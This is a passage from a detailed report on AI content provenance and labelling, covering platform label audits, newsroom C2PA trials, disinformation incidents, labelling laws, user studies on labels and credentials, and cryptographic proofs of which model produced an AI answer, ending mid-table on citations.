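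Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The IPTC then worked out why the results differed so much between platforms:

| Platform | AI content labelled | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All Google and OpenAI content, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta content, none from Google |
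| YouTube | About 50% | All OpenAI content, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some of Meta's images |

LinkedIn's software appears to read C2PA manifests but not the older IPTC entry that Meta uses, while Instagram's does the opposite. Pinterest's software reads both but couldn't interpret Google's manifests, which follow a different version of the standard from OpenAI's. That would explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest had the same score, since each apparently missed one of the three companies.

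These failures happen without an attacker or a weakness in the cryptography. Even on a correctly signed file, a reader will see no label if the platform's software looks for the information in another part of the file. The IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of record, which would take little effort. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms had the engineers to adopt C2PA immediately and lacked only the will. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, gave another explanation in 2025, saying that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without displaying it.

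The best score rose from 55% to 67% between the two tests, but the mix of AI tools and posts also changed, so this may not be a real improvement. Both tests used only AI-made content, so they measured how often platforms missed it but not how often platforms wrongly labelled real photographs. The results therefore can't be used to calculate what share of labels is correct.

They do help in judging a picture that has no label. Suppose that 10% of the pictures in a feed are AI-made, that they resemble those in the March test, and that the platform never labels a real one. An unlabelled picture on Instagram then has an 8.7% chance of being AI-made, only slightly below the original 10%. On LinkedIn or Pinterest, the chance falls to about 3.5%. But a missing label on LinkedIn is no reassurance if the picture might have come from Meta's tool.

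Platforms are still adding measures. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok is also building a guide to AI content into its app. Instagram is testing an "AI creator" label for accounts that often post AI content, according to Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*. Because the label is voluntary, it will mostly identify people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

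A reader who distrusts the platform's labels can try a detector. In August 2026, Indicator looked for tools from thirteen companies that would identify AI content, found six, and fooled all but one of them. Chatbots can be even less reliable. The Decoder describes a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave Sora videos to three chatbots. Without Sora's visible logo, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of the videos as AI-made, although OpenAI owns both products. With the logo, Gemini recognised every video, ChatGPT missed 7.5% and Grok missed 30%. Grok said one logo meant that the footage came from "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist.

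### What have newsrooms learned?

Broadcasters have mostly used credentials to mark their own genuine material. Kodera, reporting on a summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026, describes this as a reversal of expectations. People had hoped signatures would help expose fakes, but AI pictures have become so convincing that the practical task is now to sign real ones.

In 2024, the BBC's verification team, BBC Verify, attached credentials to some pictures and videos. The credentials listed the checks its journalists had made, such as comparing a clip with maps of the place. Each credential is still only a signed statement by the BBC, but readers can learn from it how the journalists checked the picture's accuracy, which they can't learn from a list of crops and exposures.

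Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, has combined credentials with watermarks in a trial with the watermarking company IMATAG. In a guide from the European Broadcasting Union, Hoffmann and colleagues cite the trial as an example of C2PA in practice. They list broadcasters in Britain, Canada and Germany among the standard's supporters, but identify uneven implementation and weak support for live streaming as obstacles. Version 2.3 of the standard later added live video.

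Provenance signing has already worked from camera to publication for a short film. In April 2026 CBC/Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster, made a video about a conference in Toronto. According to the IPTC, the crew recorded it on a Sony camera that signs its footage and edited it in Premiere, and the broadcaster signed the result. They deliberately included an AI-generated clip signed by Adobe's Firefly. The finished film has one valid credential but contains both real and synthetic footage, so a viewer has to open its history to tell them apart.

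Daily television is harder. Kodera says that broadcasters want an unbroken record "glass to glass", from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen. Every video server, archive and encoder at the station would have to keep the credential, and so would the broadcast signal and the television set. His report sets out five tasks for a station that wants to begin:

- sign pictures when the camera takes them;
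- sign under the organisation's own identity;
- find out which data the publishing system deletes;
- require C2PA support when buying equipment;
- measure how many credentials survive the journey through the newsroom.

The survival rate would be especially useful to outsiders. If a station published it, readers could judge how much a missing credential on its pictures means.

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, offers the most detailed account of a launch. CEETV's *Suspilne launches beta version of C2PA content authenticity verification technology* (2026) reports that a trial began on the broadcaster's website in July 2026. According to Suspilne, the trial started with photographs, and audio and video will follow. Readers click a "cr" mark on a picture to see who published it and what edits the publisher recorded.

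Donors covered much of the cost. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two professional cameras that sign their pictures and for subscriptions to services that transfer and process the pictures securely. The certificate company SSL.com provided two kinds of certificate for free, one for the record of edits and another that identifies Suspilne as the publisher. A volunteer mentor from the Content Authenticity Initiative helped with the engineering, and the broadcaster's own developers built the signing into its publishing system. Suspilne's announcement doesn't give a total cost, so a newsroom without such help can't use it to set a budget. Two cameras are too few to cover a war, so most of the national broadcaster's photographs will have to come from equipment that doesn't sign them.

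Suspilne's managers expect readers to be able to distinguish its original content quickly from synthetic content. This should be easier on Suspilne's own website than on platforms that delete credentials. One of its developers says users shouldn't have to understand cryptography "to know whether an image can be trusted", but his software can show only that Suspilne published the image.

The announcement came at the start of the trial, so it includes no results. The useful figures would be how many readers open the mark, how many impostors the credentials expose and how much checking time they save.

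### Four incidents

**A picture of a real event carried an AI watermark.** On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, people were sharing a picture of him held by two American drug-enforcement agents. Journalists checked it with Google's Gemini app, which found a SynthID watermark indicating that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of it. The check worked as intended, and it was much faster than tracing the picture to whoever posted it first. But the watermark was evidence only of how the picture was made, not of whether Maduro had been captured.

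**A label misleads people about real photographs.** In the spring of 2024, Meta began putting "Made with AI" on pictures whose metadata mentioned AI tools. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a basketball game and couldn't remove it. The metadata may well have been correct, because editing programs record the use of AI features even for small repairs. Meta's mistake was to treat any use of an AI tool as meaning that AI had made the picture. In July it changed the wording to "AI info", which is less misleading but less informative. Full Fact's findings in October 2026 suggest that the problem continued after the change.

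**An official source publishes an altered picture.** On 22 January 2026, US Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had taken part in a protest at a Minnesota church. Armstrong looked calm in the photograph. The White House then posted an altered version in which she appeared to be sobbing. When reporters asked about it, the White House referred them to an official's post saying that the memes would continue.

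People discovered the change by comparing the two pictures. A White House signature on the altered version would have been valid and would not have revealed the change. An edit history might have revealed it, but only if the editing program had recorded the change and the staff had kept the record. A signed and time-stamped original from the arrest would have been more useful.

**Journalists recognise fakes by their content.** After OpenAI released Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, fake videos of despairing Ukrainian soldiers who wanted to surrender spread on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X. Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* reports that NBC News analysed 21 of them. Many had incorrect or simplified uniforms and helmets, and only eight had anyone speaking Ukrainian. Such mistakes are useful when a video has lost its provenance marks, but most viewers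 wouldn't notice them, and better models make fewer. Language alone is also weak evidence, because many Ukrainian soldiers speak Russian.

In the Armstrong and Ukrainian cases, people relied on another copy of the picture or on knowledge of the subject. In the Maduro case, the watermark alone was enough to establish the picture's origin, partly because its maker had used a mainstream tool and had apparently not tried to hide that.

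### What do the laws require?

The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Rijsbosch and colleagues explain. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark all output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that they did so. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, places or events and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

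These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect a week earlier, gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply and favours combining several methods because each can fail.

Article 50 applies to finished systems such as apps, not to the developers of the models inside them. When someone generates a picture on Hugging Face, the site provides the interface but a different organisation controls the model, and Rijsbosch and colleagues were not certain which of them has to mark the picture. A small company that wanted to label only deepfakes would need a way to recognise them. Labelling everything is simpler, but customers may dislike it.

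Other governments have adopted similar rules:

| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services add visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms check the metadata and label content as AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Companies tell users that output comes from generative AI, and clearly label realistic fakes |
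| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Services label realistic synthetic content and add lasting metadata where feasible. Large platforms ask users to declare it and check what they say |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 for large AI companies, 2027 for large platforms, 2028 for makers of cameras and recorders | AI companies add hidden marks to images, video and audio, and offer a free detector. Platforms display provenance data and may not knowingly remove it. New devices offer to sign what they record |

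From January 2027, a large platform that deletes a credential it could have kept may be breaking California's platform rule, which addresses the failure that The Washington Post found. Earlier rules, including most of Europe's, focused on making AI companies add the marks, which achieves little if the next company to handle the content removes them.

All these laws require disclosure of origin, but their marking duties don't require the marked content to be accurate, and they don't cover false statements that a person writes without AI. In Brussels, the news agency can publish its photograph of the flooded street with the false caption "the bridge has collapsed" and have no duty under Article 50, because a person took the picture and wrote the caption. The AI company that generated the correct diagram of bridge scour has to mark it. A reader who took the mark as a warning about accuracy would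 therefore trust the false caption over the correct diagram.

One provision comes close to addressing accuracy. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose the AI's role, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption relies on a responsible editor, as readers do when they trust a newspaper. But the law requires only that the review took place, so a false article can still qualify if an editor approved it.

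The statement "AI was used" is so broad that it can harm honest people too. Anthropic introduced watermarks in its text because of the European rules. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, objects that such a mark puts people who use AI to help with a second language or a disability in the same category as deceivers. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) develops his criticism and takes up WITNESS's concern that editing software with C2PA built in could identify a filmmaker who sends footage to reporters anonymously. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules and helped draft Europe's code, so its objection is to how companies carry out the rules.

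Engineers complain instead about the technical standard. California's law requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which Young and colleagues consider technically infeasible. The law adds "to the extent technically feasible", and Article 50 has a similar qualification. Companies therefore don't have to do the impossible, but courts and regulators have to decide how good a mark must be, and a new attack can change the answer within months.

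Young and colleagues want laws to require only methods that are ready for use, and to raise the standard as the technology improves. They work for Microsoft, which must comply with these laws and would benefit from lower requirements. Still, the audits support part of their argument. On LinkedIn and Pinterest, the missing labels had little to do with how hard the marks were to remove. Regulators could have found most of those failures by posting a few hundred pictures and counting the labels, as Indicator did. They could also have required the platforms to read each other's formats without waiting for a better watermark.

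## How do people read credentials and AI labels?

People often treat information about where a picture or text came from as if it showed whether the content is true. In experiments, a faulty credential made readers doubt accurate posts, and an "AI-generated" label made them doubt accurate headlines. When some posts were labelled, false claims beside unlabelled photographs also became slightly more convincing. Many of these effects are small, and they depend on whether researchers ask people what they believe, whom they trust or what they support.

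### Credentials on social media posts

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment. The team, which included staff from the BBC and Adobe, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, then showed them the same posts with a button that opened each picture's history. Both times, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the picture and how far they agreed with a claim about it.

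About half the participants saw some credentials marked "incomplete", meaning that someone had edited the file without updating the record, or "invalid", meaning that someone had tampered with the record. In this group, average belief in the claims changed as follows:

| Credential | Accurate claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| No problem found | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
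| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Credentials helped most with two doctored pictures, lowering belief in the claims about them by 0.92 and 0.82 points across all participants. The credentials' histories showed the original pictures that someone had combined. But the researchers had written those histories from investigations by the fact-checking site Snopes, and a real forger would be unlikely to supply such a full account.

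Participants also treated a fault in the credential as a fault in the story, so accurate posts lost 1.24 points when their credentials were invalid. Nobody had explained the terms to them, and platforms often don't explain them either. An expired certificate can also make a credential fail, as with the Arizona image, so this reaction could count against genuine, unaltered pictures.

Some of the posts paired a genuine picture with a false claim, like the agency's flood photograph. In one, the caption on a real photograph of a meteor passing over a volcano said the meteor had fallen in. We can roughly estimate how credentials affect such posts from the published averages. For two unedited pictures on lifestyle topics, credentials raised belief in the claims by 0.21 points on average but made it no more accurate overall. Given how the researchers scored the answers, that can happen only if one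 claim was true, the other was false, and belief in both rose about equally. One pair of posts is weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect if people treat a record showing no edits as support for the caption.

Everyone rated the posts first without credentials and then with them, and no group rated them twice without credentials, so some of the change may come from reconsidering the posts. For one accurate news article, the researchers could instead compare separate groups, and an "incomplete" mark lowered belief by 0.43 points relative to a normal credential.

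### Credentials on news sites

Trust is better calibrated if it rises for reliable sources and falls for unreliable ones. Most tests by and for newsrooms measure only whether trust went up, so they can't show whether it became better calibrated.

The largest is by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. In autumn 2024 they showed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway previews of news articles from one outlet that the public trusts highly and one that it trusts less. In Britain these were the BBC and *The Sun*. Some previews had no credential, and others had one at one of three levels of detail. Participants then rated their trust in the outlet from 1 to 7:

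| What appeared under the picture | Change in trust in the outlet |
|---|---|
| Content Credentials logo only | +0.13 |
| Source, date, place and a note on edits | +0.29 |
| All of that, plus the checks made and a fuller edit history | +0.50 |

Outlets with low trust, such as *The Sun*, gained slightly more than the others, which isn't obviously good for readers. Readers' trust rose even though the credentials gave no indication of how careful an outlet was. The researchers assigned them at random, filled in some missing details themselves, and used the same placeholder text for the edits. In real life, an outlet that publishes its checks may well be more careful than one that doesn't, and some extra trust would then be reasonable. This experiment can't show whether readers would add the right amount, because it included no false stories and no AI-made pictures.

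The BBC's own research is less consistent. *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024) reports that 83% of people in a trial said they trusted the media more after seeing its credentials. The 1,200 participants chose to answer three multiple-choice questions, and people who open a credential and answer questions about it probably like the idea already. The BBC's other tests, summarised in *Media Provenance* (Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues), found a "primarily neutral impact on trust", with some increases. *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* (Research Live) adds that credentials made little difference when people already had more than medium trust in a picture.

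One BBC result is closer to a test of calibration. Without credentials, people trusted pictures from members of the public most, then stock images, then the BBC's editorial pictures. With credentials, they trusted all three equally. Equal trust is an improvement if the BBC checks all three equally well, because the source of the picture then matters little. But the tests didn't measure how often each type was misleading.

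People can judge an AI disclosure separately from the content it describes when they have time to study both. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a trial in which 15 viewers examined nine posts about the war between the United States and Iran, each with some disclosure of how its creator had used AI. Viewers who approved of a disclosure didn't consistently trust what the picture showed. Fifteen people are too few to establish how common this is, and they looked far more closely than people usually do while scrolling.

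### What does an AI label do to belief?

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT had written half of the true headlines and half of the false ones, and people had written the rest. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated how likely they were to share them.

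An "AI-generated" label lowered headline ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label, so readers didn't treat the two as equivalent. But the AI label reduced belief in both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them.

The second experiment explored why by varying what participants heard about the meaning of "AI-generated". The label had no detectable effect when they heard that AI had polished the text or written a first draft. It lowered ratings when they heard that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and also when they heard no definition. People who see an unexplained label apparently assume that no human was involved.

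*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar effect in a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteers in most of these studies. Participants read an article about a universal basic income, made to look like a BBC page. When the article ended with a line attributing it to ChatGPT, they rated it 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were also less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it. Explaining generative AI to participants beforehand reduced the drop in perceived accuracy.

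### Persuasion after a label or warning

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and then gave them an argument for it written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

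The arguments raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone told that an AI wrote them believed it, yet their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could still have reduced the persuasive effect by up to about a sixth, but probably not by much more. The label didn't significantly change judgments of accuracy either. The phrase "expert AI model" may have reassured readers more than "AI-generated" alone would, and the researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions.

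It isn't clear that the participants made a mistake. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the arguments, and a sound argument is equally good whether a machine or a professor wrote it, since readers can weigh the reasons without trusting the author.

A filmed confession is different, because it is evidence only if it really took place. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. They made a real version with an actor, a deepfake with another man's face, and a control version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. They then rated the official's guilt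 from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The second of the three experiments, with 275 people, had the fullest design:

| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29, so the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect on judgments of guilt. In the first experiment, with 175 people, warned viewers also thought the official guiltier than the control group did. In the third, a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat, and warned viewers still leaned towards believing the confession. Across the experiments, the videos influenced even people who accepted that they were fake.

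The size of the remaining effect is uncertain. Participants judged a fictional man in a fictional story, and some may have assumed that the story wouldn't mention a bribe unless he had taken one. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this framing could explain part of the result. Viewers' politics may also matter. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), a study of about 200 people, Republicans found statements in deepfake videos of President Biden more believable than Democrats or Independents did.

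### Why the results differ

Because the studies used different scales, it helps to express each change as a share of the whole scale:

| Study | What people saw | What they rated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | "Invalid" credential on accurate posts | Belief in the claim | −31% |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Specific warning on a deepfake | Belief in guilt | −25% |
| Trattner and colleagues | Full credential | Trust in the outlet | +8% |
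| Wang and colleagues | AI label on an article | Accuracy | −4% |
| Altay and Gilardi | AI label on headlines | Accuracy or sharing | −3% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label on an argument | Support for a policy | About 0 |

The two largest changes followed messages that something was wrong with the item. Changes were much smaller when a label stated only that AI had made the item. The studies also measured different outcomes. A person can doubt a claim, still trust the outlet that published it, and still find a policy argument convincing for reasons that don't depend on the claim. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the label lowered people's judgments of accuracy but not their support.

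Similarly, readers in an American study by Toff and Simon, which Altay and Gilardi cite, found news articles with an AI label less trustworthy, but no less accurate or fair. The loss of trust was much smaller when the article listed the sources that the AI had used. LeeYouk reviews 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people who admit to using AI are also trusted less. Creators who expect this have a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

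We therefore can't predict a label's effect on one outcome from its effect on another. A label may give some help to an election official who wants fewer people to believe a fabricated quotation, but it probably won't stop AI-written arguments from changing votes.

### Do labels make everything else look real?

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) found, in a study with more than 5,000 participants, that putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers apparently assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines. In a second experiment, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. Unmarked headlines then no longer looked as if they had passed a check, and the effect disappeared.

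AI labels could have the same side effect, even though they report where content came from and nobody has checked its claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged 24 social media posts as true or false. The posts were split evenly among true claims with photographs, true claims with AI images, false claims with photographs, and false claims with AI images. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and one saw labels with some mistakes.

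| Claim and picture | Correct judgments when labels were present |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, photograph | Fewer |
| True claim, photograph | No clear change |

Labels helped participants slightly in recognising false claims. They recognised 84.9% when the AI image had a label, compared with 82.1% when it didn't. But overall, labels made them slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity, a measure on which 0 means no ability to tell the two apart, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. Participants judged the claims by the label instead of thinking harder about them.

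Relying on labels worked so badly here partly because the researchers made AI images equally common with true and false claims, so a label carried no information about truth. On a real feed, a label might carry some. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 news posts are false, and that AI images accompany 40 of the false posts and 45 of the true ones. With perfect labelling, 47% of the labelled posts are false (40 ÷ 85), compared with 6.6% of the unlabelled ones (60 ÷ 915). Readers would then be right to trust unlabelled posts slightly more than they would without labels. This stops being reasonable if honest publishers begin to use AI images widely, or if liars switch to real photographs with false captions.

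The evidence for a spillover onto unlabelled items is also mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no spillover for headlines, and suggest that pictures and text may work differently. A label's effect can also depend on what readers believe about the other items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in the host only if they thought the set mixed human and AI profiles.

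### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Chesney and Citron coined the term. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how it could arise at the International Criminal Court, where a commander confronted with a video of himself giving an unlawful order might say someone had cloned his voice. Such a claim can be useful in the proceedings even if it never convinces the judges.

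*The Liar's Dividend*, by political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults on whether politicians gain support by dismissing scandals as misinformation. Participants saw reports of political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by accusing opponents of spreading lies. Both responses raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, but they largely failed when there was a video. Neither lowered people's general trust in the media.

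These experiments predate today's video generators, so the public may now find it easier to believe that a video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's results give some support for this. A general reminder that deepfakes exist, which didn't mention the video, lowered belief in a genuine video confession from 2.18 to 1.49. A specific but false warning lowered it to 1.29. In their third experiment, however, a false warning made no statistically significant difference to belief in the real video, and both experiments had small groups.

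Credentials could in theory reduce the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models a denial as more credible when people believe fakes are more common. If forgers can't produce a valid signature, nobody can plausibly deny a signed recording. But once most genuine recordings have signatures, it becomes easier to deny those that don't, such as a video from an old phone. The subject of a signed recording can also cite the forged Nikon and Pixel credentials to argue that the recording is fake.

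No published experiment appears to test whether credentials have this benefit. None of the credential studies described above included a denial of a genuine recording. A suitable test would show people a real and damaging video with or without a credential, add a denial for half of each group, and measure whether the denial helps the politician less when the credential is present. Such a test might find little benefit, because denials of video had almost no effect in the Schiff study, which leaves little for a credential to reduce.

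### Which words help?

A label can describe how content was made, such as "AI-generated", or warn of the harm it might do, such as "misleading". According to LeeYouk, Wittenberg and colleagues found that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but that a label about AI origin alone did little to change whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with them. Warnings of harm, with or without a statement about AI, were better at discouraging sharing. The experiment couldn't show whether either kind of label helped people tell true from false because, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, all its pictures were AI-made and misleading.

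Altay and Gilardi's comparison is more useful for that purpose. Their "false" label had more than three times the effect of "AI-generated", and it appeared only on false headlines. They recommend labeling false AI content as false. But someone first has to establish that it is false, whereas software can often detect AI origin by itself. A platform can therefore label many pictures "AI-generated" in the time a fact-checker needs to check one.

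Other common terms blur the two meanings. Epstein and colleagues, as summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that people correctly associated "AI generated" with AI but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to deceive them. A photographer who used AI to remove a dust spot could reasonably object to the label "manipulated". The credential's name seems to matter much less. Feng and colleagues compared "Content Credentials", "Content Attribution", "Content History" and "Content Provenance" and found no significant differences.

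Giving a reason for using AI can soften readers' reactions. LeeYouk describes a study by Li and Lu in which readers responded better to an AI-made news image when the publisher said it protected someone's privacy than when it said the image saved money. With either reason, they trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph. In another study that LeeYouk cites, long disclosures of how a newsroom used AI led readers to check sources more often, but also to trust the news less and be less willing to subscribe. The lower trust could be an improvement if those readers had trusted the news too much before, but we can't tell without a measure of accuracy.

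None of these experiments tested "captured with a camera", the phrase that YouTube uses. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention it as a promising way to certify authentic material, but their participants became more likely to believe false claims beside photographs that lacked an AI label. An explicit statement that a camera took the picture might strengthen that mistake. The flood photograph, for example, would qualify for the phrase even though the bridge is still standing.

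Platforms could state the limit in the label itself, for example "AI made this picture. Nobody has checked the caption." Höltervennhoff and colleagues urge platforms to explain that AI labels show only origin, but we don't yet know whether such explanations would prevent the side effects. The BBC's research suggests that many readers would rather have the content checked. According to Bevan and colleagues, people mainly wanted to know whether and how someone had verified a picture, and ideally wanted an independent body to verify it.

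## What does provenance say about the accuracy of an AI's answers?

Cryptography can show who sent an AI model's answer, which model generated it and whether anyone has changed the text since. A false answer can pass all three checks, because none of them compares the answer with the facts.

### Who sent the answer?

A chatbot's reply reaches the user over a secure connection but, as with any web page, the user can't later prove to anyone else what the site sent. A signature from the provider would supply that proof. *AEX* (2026) proposes a way to add signatures to APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The server puts the request and the reply into a standard form, so that identical content always has the same hash, and signs a record linking the two.

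The record has to include the request. If someone asks a model for a short story in which a bridge collapses, the signed reply on its own could be mistaken for the provider's report of a real collapse.

A publisher can also attach a Content Credential to an answer in a plain text file. The credential stops matching the text if someone changes a word or copies a single sentence into a message, which is how people usually quote text. A text watermark may survive the copying, but it doesn't show that the wording is unchanged.

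### Which model computed it?

A provider that advertises a large model can save money by answering with a smaller one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a routing service between the user and the developer could make the same switch. A signature doesn't rule out such a switch. Song points out in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the user wants to detect.

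Users can test from the outside whether a provider has switched models. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a client sends ordinary chat requests and compares the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. An audit needs at most a few hundred tokens of output. But the result is statistical evidence about the service, not about any one answer, and a provider that recognises the test questions can send those to the genuine model.

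Secure hardware can give evidence of which software produced a particular answer. The provider runs the model inside a protected part of a processor, which produces an attestation of that software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) says recent Nvidia chips can do this with little loss of speed. The user then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider, much as viewers of a Pixel photograph have to trust the phone.

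A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust either company. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without revealing them. Later it proves an equation, which Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes as:

> y = F(W, x, r)

The proof shows that y = F(W, x, r), where F is the model's exact procedure, W is the weights, x is the prompt, r is the random seed that decides between likely words, and y is the reply. If the proof system is secure, nobody can in practice prove this equation for a reply that the procedure didn't produce.

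Such proofs have become much faster, but they still take far longer than the answer itself. The systems below ran on different hardware and proved different things, so their times aren't directly comparable:

| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 59 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | About 21 seconds |
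| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |

The zkLLM figures come from a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures from *Maverick* (2026). Anthropic released its FlashProve system in November 2026. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the system's overhead at 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation. Solberg's Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is affordable for a disputed medical or legal answer but not for every chat.

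The two newer systems also have different limitations. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, and it doesn't check the random choice of words. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, so the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. In a computer's usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the format can't store 10¹⁶ + 1. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so two correct runs can differ slightly, which can change one word and then every word after it. The whole-number version avoids this,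 but its output can differ from the original model's. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in a test text.

Song's system leaves the provider's ordinary model in place and checks random samples of its work. If half the work is wrong, a single random check has a 1 in 2 chance of missing the problem, and the chance that 105 checks all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The default is 105 checks on each of three kinds of sample, or 315 in total. However, the rules allow a provider to skip just under half the work. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work requires 2,073 checks, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as many resources.

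### A false answer that passes every check

Suppose a driver asks an AI assistant at 3 p.m. on Tuesday whether the bridge has collapsed. The assistant searches the web, finds the news agency's photograph and caption, and replies, "Yes, the bridge has collapsed." The provider signs the question and the reply. A proof shows that the advertised model produced the reply from the driver's question and the search results. A local newspaper publishes the exchange with a valid Content Credential.

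Every check passes even though the bridge is still standing, because the equation y = F(W, x, r) includes the caption, as part of x, but not the bridge's actual condition. Song says the system doesn't try to protect the truth of what outside tools return, such as search results.

If the search results conflict, the model might answer yes in 60% of runs and no in 40%, depending on the random seed. Two drivers could then ask the same question and receive opposite answers, each with a valid proof. At most one of the answers is right, so a valid proof can't imply that an answer is true.

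### Citations as provenance for claims

Many assistants name their sources, which gives the reader a provenance record for each claim. The reader can check three things about a citation:

| Check | What software can do | The driver's answer, citing the agency |
|---|---|---|
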